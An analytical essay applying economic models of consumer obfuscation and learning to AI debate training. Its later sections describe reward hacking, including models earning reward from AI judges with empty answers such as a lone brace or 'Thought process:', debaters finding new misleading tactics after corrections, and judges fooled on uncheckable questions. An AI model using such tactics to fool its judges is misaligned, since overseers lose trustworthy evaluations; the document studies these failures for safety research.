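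In one economic model, several firms sell the same product to naive customers. Each firm sets an advertised price and a hidden one, and customers ignore the hidden price unless a firm reveals it. Revealing it is free. One firm can pay to invent a way of charging a higher hidden price.

The invention's value depends on whether competition can push the advertised price low enough to cancel out the hidden profits. Suppose the product costs $100 to supply and firms can hide a charge of $50, so competition brings the advertised price down to $50. The inventor then finds a way to hide $70, and its rivals copy the trick only well enough to hide $60. They cut their advertised price to $40. The inventor goes just below $40, takes the whole market and makes almost $10 per customer, because it can hide $10 more than its rivals. If they had copied the trick fully, the inventor would have made nothing.

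For some products the advertised price can't fall that far. A bank that paid people large sums to open accounts would attract many who took the money and never used the account, so the price has a floor, which Heidhues and colleagues put at about zero. Hidden charges on credit cards and bank accounts can bring in much more than the product costs to supply. Once the advertised price reaches the floor, a bigger hidden charge is extra profit for every firm that uses it. An inventor with a quarter of the market keeps a quarter of the total gain even if every competitor copies the trick the next day. If the firms all copied an improvement to the product instead, the inventor would gain nothing, because neither its price nor its market share would change.

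The inventor may even want to be copied. Suppose four equal firms sell an account that costs $20 to run and is worth $35 to a customer, with a free sign-up and $60 in hidden fees. Each firm makes $40 on a quarter of the customers, or $10 per customer in the market. A firm that exposed the fees could offer the account openly for just under $35, win every customer and make nearly $15 on each, so the hidden fees wouldn't last. If one firm invents a way to hide $100 in fees instead and shares the method with the others, each firm makes $20 per customer in the market. That is more than it could make by exposing the fees, so no firm does. Without the invention the inventor would have earned nothing, so it would pay up to $20 per customer in the market for it.

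By the same arithmetic, competition could still protect customers. With ten equal firms, each would earn only $8 from keeping quiet, so exposure would be profitable again. But if the product is worth less to customers than it costs to supply, exposure is never profitable, because nobody who understood the price would buy it. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that profitable deception is likely to be more common in industries that sell such products.

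Heidhues and colleagues point to credit-card teaser rates and complicated repayment schedules, which competitors copied quickly, as consistent with this. That is suggestive, but firms might have introduced those features for other reasons. A bigger limitation for the question of repeated obfuscation is that, in their model, the firm invents only once and naive customers never learn. They show that a firm may have good reason to pay for a trick it can't keep to itself, but not that it can keep finding new ones at a constant cost, which Carlin and Manso need for refreshing to continue forever.

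### Teaching buyers or regulating sellers

The hotel example also shows how education can hurt people who don't receive it. *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2017) builds on Gabaix and Laibson's model and finds that customers who learn to make better decisions gain, but the firms' response raises prices for others.

Suppose a campaign reduces the naive share of hotel guests from 80% to 60%. Hilton's discount depends on what naive guests spend on extras, so its advertised price rises from $84 to $88. The fifth of guests who were newly educated used to pay $104 in total and now pay $98, including the dollar value of the nuisance of avoiding the extras. Every other guest is $4 worse off. The average guest is $2 worse off, because more people go to the trouble of avoiding extras that cost Hilton nothing to provide. If the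 campaign had brought the naive share below half, hotels could have switched to openly advertising the price of extras and made them cheap enough that nobody bothered to avoid them, and everyone would have paid $100 in total.

So a small programme can do harm and a large one can work, as in Carlin and Manso's model, but for a different reason. In their model, the provider earns a fixed amount from each type of buyer, so education doesn't change what other people pay for a given fund, whereas in the hotel market naive guests pay for everyone else's discount. Kosfeld and Schüwer also let banks guess which customers are naive, for example from their education, and offer open prices only to the rest. They think education is more likely to lead to this sorting than to full disclosure. In an earlier version, *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (2011), they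 found that subsidies to firms that sell the extras openly and cheaply could raise welfare, while subsidies to consumers had no effect on it.

Gu and Wenzel (2020), in *Curbing Obfuscation*, compare education with regulation. Consumers in their model don't buy products they can't understand, so a firm that obfuscates loses some of its customers. It may obfuscate anyway, because those customers then understand only the rival's offer, so the rival can charge them more and has less reason to start a price war. Gu and Wenzel consider the most likely outcome in an established market to be that one of two firms is completely transparent and charges more on average, while the other obfuscates.

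Education and regulation can both help buyers while increasing wasteful spending on obfuscation. Suppose a unit of obfuscation confuses 40% of buyers and costs the firm 0.1, where the product is worth 1 to each buyer. The obfuscating firm then confuses 37.5% of them. If education reduces the effect of a unit from 40% to 30%, the firm obfuscates, and so spends, about a fifth more, but the confused share still falls to 33%. If regulation instead doubles the cost of a unit, the firm obfuscates a third less and the confused share falls to 25%, but the firm's spending on obfuscation rises by a third.

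Gu and Wenzel find that regulation always reduces obfuscation if it makes additional obfuscation more expensive. Education can backfire, even for buyers, if it makes them less careful and further obfuscation more effective on them. They also find that each firm obfuscates less as competitors enter, the reverse of Carlin's 2009 result. The main difference is that a firm in their market loses the customers it confuses, whereas in Carlin's it keeps a share of them.

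In Carlin and Manso's market, too, a rule that raised the cost of a refresh would reduce or end refreshing. But the form of the rule matters. In Gu and Wenzel's *Strategic obfuscation and consumer protection policy* (2014), where some firms are more prominent than others, a limit on obfuscation may fail because the less prominent firms respond by obfuscating more. Regulators also have to recognise tricks, and Heidhues and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to tell exploitative inventions from useful ones reliably. They also think that requiring approval for every new contract would probably discourage both.

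### Complexity that informs

In all these models, obfuscation is pure waste. Real complexity is harder to judge because a complicated document sometimes contains useful information. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) models company managers who must report news to investors and can choose how complex to make the report. A simple report leaves out detail, but every investor can understand it. A complex report may contain more information, which only sophisticated investors understand, or it may be padding. Unsophisticated investors can see that a report is complex, but they can't tell whether it is informative or padded.

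If enough investors are sophisticated, or simplifying loses a lot of information, managers with very good news write complex, informative reports so that the market reacts as strongly as possible. Those with very bad news pad their reports to weaken the reaction. Managers with news in between write simply. Complexity therefore follows a U-shape, highest at both extremes, and Aghamolla and Smith found the same pattern in American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. The differences were small, about a tenth of a point on a readability index that averaged about 19.5.

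In this model, investors who can't follow a complex report would often be wrong to treat it as bad news. In the equilibrium that always exists, complex reports are more often informative than padded, and share prices rise on average after them. When a simple report can convey nearly as much as a complex one, there is also an equilibrium in which prices fall on average after complex reports. Unsophisticated investors would need to know which equilibrium the market was in before they could learn anything useful from a report's complexity.

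## Evidence from real and laboratory markets

Carlin and Manso's cycle requires buyers to learn and firms to change their products in response. Economists have good evidence that buyers learn, including data from millions of credit card statements. The evidence that firms respond to this learning is much weaker. It is mostly findings that complicated products cost more, which could be true for other reasons.

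### How quickly borrowers learn and forget

Credit card fees are a convenient place to look for learning because the feedback is quick. A borrower who pays late finds a charge on the next statement. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from 2002 to 2004. They looked at late fees, fees for exceeding the credit limit, and fees for withdrawing cash. New accounts paid about $14 a month in these fees, and the amount fell by about 75% over the first four years. The share of accounts paying each fee in a given month fell as follows:

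| Fee | New accounts | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

For late fees, middle-aged borrowers made half of their eventual improvement in about six months, and young borrowers took about a year. These speeds would correspond to a λ of roughly 1.4 and 0.7 in the market model, so the value of 1 in Carlin and Manso's example looks realistic for this kind of mistake.

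Borrowers also forgot what they had learned. Someone who had paid a late fee last month was about 40% less likely than average to pay one this month, but the effect had almost vanished after a year. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it shrank by 10 to 20% every month. Higher-income borrowers learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot more slowly.

Nobody observed what these borrowers knew, so fees might have fallen for reasons other than learning. Agarwal and colleagues checked several other explanations. Borrowers did not spend less as their accounts aged, their credit scores barely changed, and few stopped using the card after paying a fee. In the month after a late fee, people were especially likely to pay more than two weeks early, which looks like a response to the fee. Agarwal and colleagues still describe their results as suggestive correlations because they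 ran no experiment.

In Carlin and Manso's model, non-experts forget nothing until the provider refreshes its funds. Suppose instead that, in their example with λ = 1, informed non-experts also forget at a rate of 10% a month. Sophistication then levels off at about 72%, where people forget as fast as others learn. The remaining 28% of buyers are uninformed, almost the same as the average in the original example, but the provider never refreshes, because a refresh would add only about 0.5 to profit and cost 1. In this example, forgetting at more than about 5% a month is enough to end refreshing. Buyers can therefore stay confused for years without any new obfuscation, so lasting confusion in a market doesn't show that firms are renewing it.

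### Remembering or switching on automatic payment

Some of what looks like learning may be a change of settings. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) studied about 243,000 British credit cards opened in 2013 and 2014. Late fees again fell sharply over the first few months. The entire fall came from people who set up automatic payments after paying late. Everyone else who had paid late kept paying late in about one month in five, although they had less debt than the people who switched to automatic payments.

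The first version of the paper described this as evidence that consumers do not learn. Referees objected that setting up automatic payment could itself count as learning, and the revised version avoids the question. For the market model, the important difference is that automatic payment keeps protecting cardholders even when they stop thinking about it, whereas those who rely on memory can forget. But automatic payment does not prevent other charges, and people who automate only the minimum payment may pay more interest.

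Gathergood and colleagues point out that automatic payment was not yet widespread in the United States in 2002 to 2004. The earlier borrowers may have relied on memory, which would explain why their lessons faded.

### Rising complexity in European investment products

The best-known evidence of growing complexity comes from structured products, which are investments that pay out according to a formula fixed in advance. The French bank Crédit Agricole sold one called Jayanne 4 in 2007 and collected more than €2 billion. The product credited investors with 5% for each of the first three years, and another 5% for each later year in which none of four stock indices was below its starting level. After eight years, investors would get their money back plus the greater of the total credits and an average of the indices' performance. They earned 1.8% a year.

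Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, used software to analyse descriptions of 53,541 such products, which banks sold in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. They measured complexity in three ways: the number of features in the payout formula, the number of scenarios it covered, and the length of its description. Complexity rose by more than 15% over the period, even after they adjusted for changes in the mix of countries, sellers and product types. Banks added features to existing formulas and gradually withdrew the simpler products.

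Banks also advertised higher returns on more complex products. Célérier and Vallée define a product's headline rate as its yearly return in the best case. Headline rates were about 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra feature. To find out what the banks earned, they calculated the fair value of 141 products based on the same stock index. The banks' undisclosed markup averaged 0.76% a year and was 0.34 points higher for each extra feature. Among products that had matured, yearly returns were about 0.4 points lower for each extra feature.

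This is good evidence that complexity was profitable, but it doesn't show that banks were responding to buyers who had come to understand the old products. Buyers had little opportunity to learn. The average product ran for 4.2 years, some ran for more than ten, and leaving early was expensive, so most investors stayed in and learned how well they had done only at the end. A bank whose customers learn this slowly has little reason to update its products.

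Célérier and Vallée's own explanation focuses more on interest rates. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, the products' headline rates fell by only about a third of a point, and the products became more complex and riskier. The banks seem to have used complicated formulas to keep advertising the returns that savers were used to. That would make complexity rise even if buyers learned nothing.

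A refresh can also leave complexity unchanged. The provider in Carlin and Manso's money-fund example could swap the fees on its funds once a year, and a measure of complexity would show no trend. The model depends on whether old knowledge stops being useful, and none of Célérier and Vallée's three measures can detect that.

### Index funds and Carlin and Manso's untested prediction

Evidence from structured products is hard to interpret because a complicated formula might give some buyers something they want. Index funds that track the S&P 500 avoid most of this problem, since they all hold nearly the same shares. In 2019, Schwab's fund earned 31.46% before expenses and Deutsche's earned 31.47%. Schwab charged 0.02%, while the most expensive version of Deutsche's fund cost 5.06% for an investor who held it for one year. Schwab used 14 words to explain that its fund tracked the index, and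 Deutsche used 60.

deHaan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds*, found the same pattern in 38 of these funds between 1994 and 2017. Funds with higher fees had wordier explanations of their expenses, repeated more text from one part of the prospectus to another, and had more complicated sets of fees and share classes. A typical difference in how hard the expense section was to read (one standard deviation) went with fees 0.28 to 0.45 percentage points higher. The total length of the prospectus, however, had no clear relationship with fees. Overall, retail investors paid an extra $358 million in 2017 by holding the more expensive funds.

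The pattern fits strategic obfuscation but doesn't prove that the funds intended it. Co-author Chloe Xie told MIT Sloan, the business school where she teaches, that such behaviour could have evolved unintentionally, perhaps because funds were copying other financial firms.

It also provides little evidence about renewal, because deHaan and colleagues were testing Carlin's 2009 model, in which investors choose only once. Some of their incidental findings are relevant to renewal but offer little support for it. Expensive funds updated their prospectuses no more often than cheap ones. The cheap funds also tended to be older, whereas in Carlin and Manso's example the cheap fund is the new one and the provider raises the fees on the old one. Neither finding is decisive, because funds update prospectuses for many routine reasons and the example concerns funds within a single family.

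Neither Célérier and Vallée nor deHaan and colleagues tested the model's prediction that products change more often where prices are more dispersed. Carlin and Manso suggested comparing groups of similar funds to see whether the groups with more dispersed prices have more share classes. deHaan and colleagues came close to this test when they found that the more expensive S&P 500 funds had more share classes, but they compared funds within one group rather than comparing different groups.

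Even the suggested test would be weak, because a fund family might have launched all its share classes in the same year and left them alone since. A more convincing test would follow a fund family over time and check whether it changed its line-up once most of its customers had moved to the cheapest fund. Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for the change, such as a new regulation or a merger.

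### What happened when regulators removed a trick

Regulation also provides evidence of how easily firms find replacements. If a new trick is always available at modest cost, banning an old one should have little lasting effect. In the United States, the CARD Act of 2009 limited several credit card fees. According to figures that Gathergood and colleagues cite, card issuers had been collecting about $300 million a month in fees for exceeding credit limits, and these fees almost disappeared. Late fees fell from about $900 million to about $600 million a month.

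*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 150 million accounts and found that the fee limits reduced borrowers' overall costs by 1.7% of their average balances a year. For borrowers with the lowest credit scores, the reduction was more than 5.5%. Since overall costs fell, the issuers did not make up all of the lost fees with other charges.

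In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American funds, required a short plain-English summary at the front of each prospectus. deHaan and colleagues found that the index funds with the most complex prospectuses then improved them more than other index funds did. Those funds also lost market share and were more likely to close. The rule change coincided with the financial crisis, so the researchers caution that it may not have caused these effects.

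Both cases are evidence against the idea that firms can replace a lost trick immediately and at little cost. They are less informative about the long run, since the credit card study appeared within five years of the law. A regulator's ban also differs from buyers learning to spot a trick, because a firm that invents a replacement for a banned fee risks another ban.

### Buyers who keep making mistakes in the laboratory

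In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the value of every product and so knows when a buyer has made a mistake. Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, recruited 48 students for markets with two sellers and two buyers. Sixteen students were buyers, 16 sold to them, and 16 sold to computerised buyers that never made mistakes. They traded for 30 rounds.

Each seller could state a product's value as a single number or split it into as many as five, at no cost. One product might have a price of 50 and scores of 0, 4, 4, 11 and 36, which the buyer had to multiply by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and add up. The other might have a price of 45 and a single value of 73. The buyer had 15 seconds to work out that the first was the better deal, with a value 36 above its price, compared with 28 for the second. After each round, buyers saw both prices and what they had earned, and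 they could look back at earlier rounds.

Buyers chose wrongly about 30% of the time and showed only weak signs of improvement after the first five rounds. They were about 35 percentage points more likely to make a mistake when at least one seller had split its product's value, though splitting it further made little difference. The mistakes cost buyers only about 6% of what they could have earned. Prices were higher than in the markets with computerised buyers.

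A larger experiment gave people better feedback and more time. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) had 294 people play 30 rounds in pairs. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could have the computer present it as a sum of up to 20 numbers. The receiver had a minute to guess the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Both players then saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. Players switched roles at random, so receivers had usually been senders and knew why someone might send a long report.

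Fully rational receivers would treat a long report as a sign of a low number, so senders would keep their reports short for every number except the lowest. In practice, senders used reports of more than five numbers over half the time. They did so mainly when the secret number was low, and they benefited because receivers guessed too high when it was low or in the middle. Receivers still made this error in the second half of the experiment.

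Jin and colleagues trace the mistakes to wrong beliefs about which numbers senders hide and to overconfidence in arithmetic. When asked afterwards, about 13% of participants overestimated the average number behind complex reports. About 34% overestimated how well they had done on a test of adding up 20 numbers. A receiver who hurriedly reaches a total of 7 should suspect an error, because senders rarely hide a 7 in a complex report, but an overconfident receiver guesses 7 anyway.

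Receivers do better when the sender stays silent than when the sender gives a long report. In a related experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin let senders withhold the number. Receivers were too trusting at first, but with repeated feedback they learned to treat silence as bad news. Silence may be easier to learn to distrust because receivers given a long report calculate a total themselves and believe it.

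These experiments test a different kind of learning from the one in Carlin and Manso's market. The values changed every round, so there was no best product to remember. Participants could get better only at arithmetic or at being suspicious, skills that stay useful when products change. The lack of improvement gives some support to Carlin and Manso's assumption that non-experts never gain lasting skill. But the sessions were short (Kalayci and Potters's took about 75 minutes), and few people get much faster at mental arithmetic in that time. Fund buyers might learn more over several years.

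### When buyers learn to avoid complexity

Buyers don't have to understand a complicated product if they can learn to avoid it. Fehr and Wu (2025), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, tested this in 20-round markets with six sellers, who could attach extra features to a basic product. Finding out each feature's value and price took buyers time, which cost them money. When Fehr and Wu showed buyers each product's overall value directly, competition drove prices down to cost within a few rounds.

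In one version, the features added no value and only split the price into more pieces. In half of the markets, complexity stayed high and sellers kept a substantial share of the gains from trade. In the other half, complexity declined and buyers eventually received almost all the gains. Buyers in those markets had noticed that complicated products were usually worse deals, and had begun to avoid them even when one was just as good as a simpler product.

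In another version, the features were worth more to buyers than they cost to make, so products with more features were usually better. Sellers put the worst features at the end of the list, where buyers were least likely to look. In about 40% of cases, buyers examined at most one product. Even after prices had settled, sellers kept about a third of the gains from trade. Avoiding complex products would have cost these buyers money, much as in Aghamolla and Smith's model of company reports.

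The markets where complexity declined are the clearest case of sellers responding to what buyers had learned, but those sellers had few alternatives to simplifying. Fehr and Wu's sellers could only add or remove features, so they could not confuse buyers in another way once buyers had become wary of long lists.

The same limit applies to the other experiments, including one by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. In *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (2024), some sellers had to state a single price, while others could divide it into as many as 16 parts. Dividing prices raised the rate of buyer mistakes from just over 1% to about 18% and the average price paid by more than 70%. A seller could also win sales from a cheaper rival by making its own price more complex. The experiment shows people using confusion to compete, but the sellers were choosing only how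 much of one known kind to use.

An experiment could come closer to Carlin and Manso's model by letting sellers pay a fee at any time to switch to a new price format. The experimenter could then see whether sellers switched when buyers' mistakes became rare, and whether buyers recovered faster from the fifth new format than from the first.

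## What the market model predicts for debate training

Carlin and Manso suggest that their model could also apply to credit cards, mortgages and health care, but they don't discuss AI. Applying the model to debate training is an inference, and nobody has shown that it holds there. Its predictions are specific enough that an experiment could contradict them.

### Translating the terms

| Term | In the fund market | In debate training |
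|---|---|---|
| Refresh | A new line-up of funds | A misleading tactic that is new to the judge |
| c | The cost of changing the funds | The training effort needed to find the tactic |
| b − a | Extra profit from a confused buyer | Extra reward from a fooled judge |
| λ | How quickly buyers find the best fund | How quickly developers correct the judge |
| x0 | The share of buyers who are experts | The judge's skill against tactics it has never seen |

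The cost c is the hardest of these to picture, because a debater can change tactics only by producing a new one by chance and earning reward with it often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how long this takes for a single model with no opponent. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes mark an answer correct even when it is empty, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They planted 14 tactics of this kind in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates and predicted which would take over.

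The predictor, called exposure, is the expected number of times per training step that the model uses a tactic and the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where any tactic took off, the tactic with the highest exposure took off first. Tactics were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before taking off, so c can be roughly measured in training steps as a few hundred rewards divided by the tactic's exposure. With an exposure of 5, that is about 100 steps. Without planting, c was far higher. The original model used the 14 tactics only 19 times in total in about 175,000 answers. Even if the judge had accepted every one, collecting 234 rewards at that rate would have taken more than 8,000 steps.

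The extra reward, b − a, depends on what the model could have earned honestly. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that scores each answer against others to the same question, with eight answers per group. An answer gets seven times as much credit when it is the only one the judge accepts as when it is one of seven. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only answer that the judge accepts. Planted tactics spread in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

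A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to x0. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 98% and 93%. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run.

The refresh is the part of the market model that fits debate training least well. New funds make a buyer's old knowledge useless, but a judge that has learned to spot one tactic can still spot it after the debaters switch to another. The judge's sophistication returns to its starting level only if the new tactic is so different that what the judge learned about the old one doesn't help.

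### Four predictions

With a fixed judge, λ is zero, so the debaters gain nothing by replacing a tactic that works. The model therefore predicts one lasting tactic rather than a series of them. This fits the run without a critic, where Kenton and colleagues saw a single trick spread to nearly every answer.

However, the first tactic a model finds may not be the best one. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model first learned to answer with a lone brace, which the judge accepted on 69% of problems, and later switched to "Thought process:", which it accepted on 86%. Once nearly every answer uses the same trick, another can replace it only if the judge accepts it more often. Training against a fixed judge may therefore produce several tactics in turn, but each should work better than the last, and the sequence should end.

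If developers update the judge slowly, the market model predicts that a new tactic will keep appearing each time the judge learns to reject the old one. An experimenter can distinguish this from the switching under a fixed judge by showing the old tactic to the current judge. A fixed judge will accept it as often as before, while an updated judge should mostly reject it. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues imitated a correction by using a rule to block one tactic. The trained model exploited a different tactic in all four runs, and exposure correctly predicted the new tactic in three of them.

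Up to a point, updating the judge faster should make tactics turn over more often and lower the average share of misleading arguments the judge accepts, as faster learning does for fund buyers. An experimenter who only counted new tactics could therefore conclude that an improving judge was getting worse.

Fast enough updates should end the turnover if new tactics are hard to find. In the model, this happens when λc exceeds (b − a)(1 − x0). In training, it could happen if developers correct the judge before a tactic earns enough reward to spread. A tactic with an exposure of 5 collects about 250 rewards in its first 50 steps, so correcting the judge every 50 steps might stop many such tactics. But someone would have to notice the tactic while it was succeeding in only 2% of answers.

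*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit. Its method trains a "hacker" model against an "auditor" model that learns to detect the hacker's exploits. If the auditor improves too quickly, the hacker gets no useful training signal, so the method pauses the auditor's updates until the hacker is evading detection again.

When new tactics are easy to find, even very fast correction may not be enough. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to score well under simulated regulations in areas such as finance and health care. After each round of training, they added a rule against every loophole it had exploited. The model kept finding new and subtler loopholes. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result for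 the rubrics that AI judges use to grade answers. After a first repair, an adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The repairs still raised the share of tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1% to 33%. Neither experiment included a debate opponent who could point out the exploits.

Whether a judge's retraining counts as fast depends on how quickly the debaters adapt. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to beat that filter. If its owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers adapt only once a week, they have to write emails that will still get through after retraining. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both arrangements settle down under certain conditions. Their results don't rule out the predicted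 turnover in debate, because they assume that spammers choose from a fixed range of options and that the filter's owner knows which emails were spam. Endless turnover requires debaters to keep finding tactics that the judge has not yet learned to handle.

The last prediction concerns debaters that get better at finding tactics, which lowers c. In the fund example, with λ = 1 and x0 = 50%, the average uninformed share is 27% when c is 1, 43% when c is 0.1 and 48% when c is 0.01. Developers could offset a tenfold fall in c by correcting the judge ten times faster, but they would have to keep speeding up as the debaters improved. Otherwise the judge's average performance would fall towards x0, and only its general skill would still protect it. A judge that sees through 90% of misleading arguments based on unfamiliar tactics will accept at most 10% of them, however low c falls and however quickly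 the debaters change tactics.

### When nobody finds out that the judge was fooled

A fund buyer can look up the fees in a prospectus, but a judge has no such check on the questions where developers most need debate. On those questions, λ may be close to zero even if developers retrain the judge every day. Retraining a judge on its own past verdicts teaches it to repeat its mistakes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its evaluator can settle on shared errors when developers update them together without outside evidence of what people want.

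The same difficulty arises in markets for credence goods, which are products or services whose quality the buyer may be unable to check even after using them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking cooler. If the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, the owner may find out when the leak comes back. But if the mechanic fits a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, the car runs well and the owner never learns that the cooler was unnecessary. In one study they review, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The researchers could count the bad advice only because they already knew that the patient's teeth were fine.

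Some of a judge's mistakes will become known in the same way as the leak. If it approves faulty software, the program may crash, but if it approves a flawed plan for a ten-year research programme, people may not notice the flaw for a long time, if ever. Training would favour tactics that work on questions nobody can check, because those tactics keep earning reward after developers have corrected the others.

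In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one Gemma model both answered school mathematics problems and judged the answers without access to the correct solutions. In three of five training runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the model's accuracy did not measurably change. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers at the start and 75% to 82% by the end.

A few uncorrected mistakes by the judge can also cause many more by the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who receive a verdict after each debate but never see the true answer. It proves that, for some problems, debaters can make at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is sound, but *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. A learner who saw labels directly, with *k* of them wrong, could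 keep its mistakes close to *k* over a long enough period. The theorem describes the worst case and concerns learning by the debaters, not the judge. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume a judge with a 1% error rate will produce debaters with a 1% error rate.

Developers can raise λ by paying experts to check a sample of debates. Suppose the experts check 100 of 10,000 debates, and a tactic appears in 5% of debates. They will see about five examples, which may be enough to recognise the tactic if they can tell that the arguments are misleading. They probably can't if the tactic is an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate, and in that case checking more debates doesn't help.

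When λ is close to zero, the model predicts few refreshes, so a developer would see little change in tactics even if the judge still accepted almost as many misleading arguments as at the start. On questions without known answers, stable tactics are therefore weak evidence that the judge has learned to reject misleading arguments.

### An opponent who is paid to expose the trick

A debate critic gains directly from exposing a trick, whereas a rival in the hotel market gained no customers by exposing a hidden charge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that exposed the proposer's trick and won all eight votes would raise its own reward to 1 and cut the proposer's to zero.

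A tactic therefore has to fool the judge even after the critic replies. The critic could protect even a fixed judge by learning to expose tactics that the judge would never have recognised alone. The proposer would then need a new tactic, so turnover could occur with λ at zero. To find out whether the judge itself has learned, an experimenter would have to test it on the old arguments without the critic, or with a critic from an earlier stage of training.

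How much the critic helps depends partly on the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a well-informed critic helped only when the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to check. The benefit disappeared when the judge merely summarised that position as testimony. The critic is also rewarded just as much for discrediting a correct answer as for exposing a false one, so it too has an incentive to find misleading tactics. The market model doesn't capture this possibility, because only one side in it obfuscates.

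Rivalry can even prevent debaters from learning the truth. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that competing debaters can never learn to answer reliably, but that cooperating debaters can learn after a limited number of mistakes.

### Debaters that don't plan their next trick

Carlin and Manso's provider weighs the cost of a refresh against future profit, whereas standard reinforcement learning simply reinforces whatever earns more reward from the current judge. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out that ordinary learning agents treat other agents as a static part of their environment. They designed an alternative in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect the other's next update, but debate training doesn't normally use it.

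An ordinary debater will therefore not save a good trick for later to avoid alerting the judge, or stop experimenting because a new trick would earn too little reward before the next correction. The formula for t* is unlikely to give the right number of training steps between tactics, and the sharp boundary between endless refreshing and none will probably blur. Chance also matters more. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge would have accepted a different tactic more often than the one that had taken over, but the model never switched because it had stopped producing that alternative.

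The four predictions depend less on this difference than the formula does. They require only that a tactic loses reward once the judge recognises it and that finding another takes time. Slow correction should still make tactics last, because training keeps rewarding what works.

Some training methods might give debaters the provider's foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms whose output changes the people or data they later encounter, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. They found that adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the algorithm learns, could make it exploit this influence. If developers trained debaters this way while also updating the judge, the debaters might learn to shape what the judge learned from them.

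## Theory of judges who learn from past debates

Carlin and Manso assume that non-experts lose everything they have learned when the line-up of funds changes. Online learning theory instead assumes a learner that forgets nothing. The learner predicts the answer to each case in turn, then finds out whether it was right. If a judge learns this way, the theory can be used to calculate how many times debaters will ever fool it.

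### How many mistakes a judge has to make

Suppose one of 1,024 known rules separates misleading arguments from honest ones, but the judge doesn't know which. After every debate, it learns the correct verdict. To decide each debate, the judge applies all the rules that have never been wrong and goes with the majority. If its verdict is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the judge discards them. The first mistake leaves at most 512 rules, the second at most 256, and the tenth leaves only the right one. The judge therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, however many debates it hears and however cleverly the debaters choose their arguments. With N rules the limit is log₂ N, so a judge with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes.

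Judges can learn to see through tricks permanently only if they find out the truth, which they often won't. If experts check a random 1% of debates, the expected number of mistakes can reach 1,000, because the judge learns from only one mistake in a hundred.

The right rule also has to be on the list. If every rule is sometimes wrong, the judge can halve a rule's voting weight after each error instead of discarding it. Littlestone and Warmuth showed that this adds a moderate number of mistakes. If the best of the 1,024 rules errs 50 times, the judge errs at most 144 times.

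The number of possible rules can badly overstate how hard it is to learn the right one. In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the exact measure of this difficulty, now called the Littlestone dimension. It is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible judge by picking each argument and then declaring the judge's verdict wrong. The opponent can continue only while at least one rule fits everything it has declared.

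If exactly one tactic out of infinitely many is misleading, the dimension is 1, because the judge can trust every tactic until one fools it, and then it knows which one is misleading. But if any combination of K tactics might be misleading, the dimension is K, because learning about one tactic doesn't help the judge assess the others. Debaters who never run out of unrelated tactics can therefore fool the judge forever. The case with unrelated tactics is close to Carlin and Manso's market.

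A judge can also keep making mistakes forever when the tactics are closely related. Suppose an argument is misleading if its share of padding exceeds some threshold. If the judge measures padding in whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible thresholds and the opponent can force six mistakes. If the judge measures padding with unlimited precision, the opponent can force any number of mistakes by presenting an argument with 50% padding, then one with 25% or 75%, and continuing to halve the range in which the threshold could lie. Whatever method the judge uses, some threshold makes all of its verdicts on these arguments wrong.

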